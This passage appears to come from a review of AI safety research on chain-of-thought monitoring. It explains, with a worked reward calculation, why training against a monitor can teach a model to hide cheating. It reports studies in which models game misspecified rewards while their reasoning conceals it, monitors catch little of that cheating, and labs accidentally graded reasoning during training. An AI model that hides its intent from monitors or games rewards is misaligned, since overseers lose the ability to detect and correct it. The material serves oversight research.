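The models that combined filtering with circuit breakers kept about the same general knowledge. But they were not chatbots, and the tests measured knowledge of biology rather than responses to harmful requests. The results show that circuit breakers can complement another defense against the same risk, but not that they would work as well with safety reasoning as with filtering.

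### Training on the signals that monitors read

If developers train a model to make its reasoning or activations look safe to a monitor, the model might learn to hide misbehavior instead of avoiding it. For this reason, deliberative alignment hides the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a set of tests and loses 2 points if a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. Honest attempts pass half the time, so they earn 0.5 points on average. Cheating always passes. If the monitor catches 80% of the cheating that the model describes openly, open cheating earns an average of 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 points. If it catches only 10% of the cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 points. Training would eliminate open cheating but favor hidden cheating over honest work.

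*CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that including a reasoning monitor in the training reward helped when the pressure was light, but that stronger pressure could teach a model to hide its intent. The paper recommends against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly that developers shouldn't train on whatever they use to detect misbehavior.

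The principle should apply to activations too, although the direct evidence concerns text. CRAFT, for example, rewards a model for activations that look safe. A probe trained to recognize the same pattern would then be weak evidence of safety, because the model was trained to produce that pattern. Developers can still use activations in training, as circuit breakers do, but they need to check the result with a signal that was not used in training.

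Keeping monitors out of the reward doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will be informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, while their reasoning mostly discussed staying within it. Across three such tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the wrong reward, even though no one had trained the models to evade the monitor.

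Developers can restore some of the lost information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. For one prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of reasoning $z_k$, each with an answer. The reward for answer $o_i$ compares its probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all $n$ chains:

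$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $|o_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose there are two chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other chain. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the answer were equally likely after both chains, the reward would be 0, because the reasoning would give no information about it. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

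Anwar and colleagues tried this training on a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, so avoiding the damage is better than trying to repair it. On models without such damage, the same training helped both text monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behavior, which few methods have been shown to do.

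The main precaution is to keep the reasoning hidden from the systems that assign rewards, but developers have sometimes exposed it by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that graders could see the reasoning in some training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this after building a system that detects such mistakes automatically. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

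Developers also test whether the reasoning is still informative. OpenAI introduced tests for this in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and released many of them in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend that companies regularly publish five indicators, including how much harmful behavior evades the monitor and how much detection improves when the monitor can read the reasoning. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some of these indicators, but none reports all five. They also doubt that bad publicity will be enough to protect monitoring, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.
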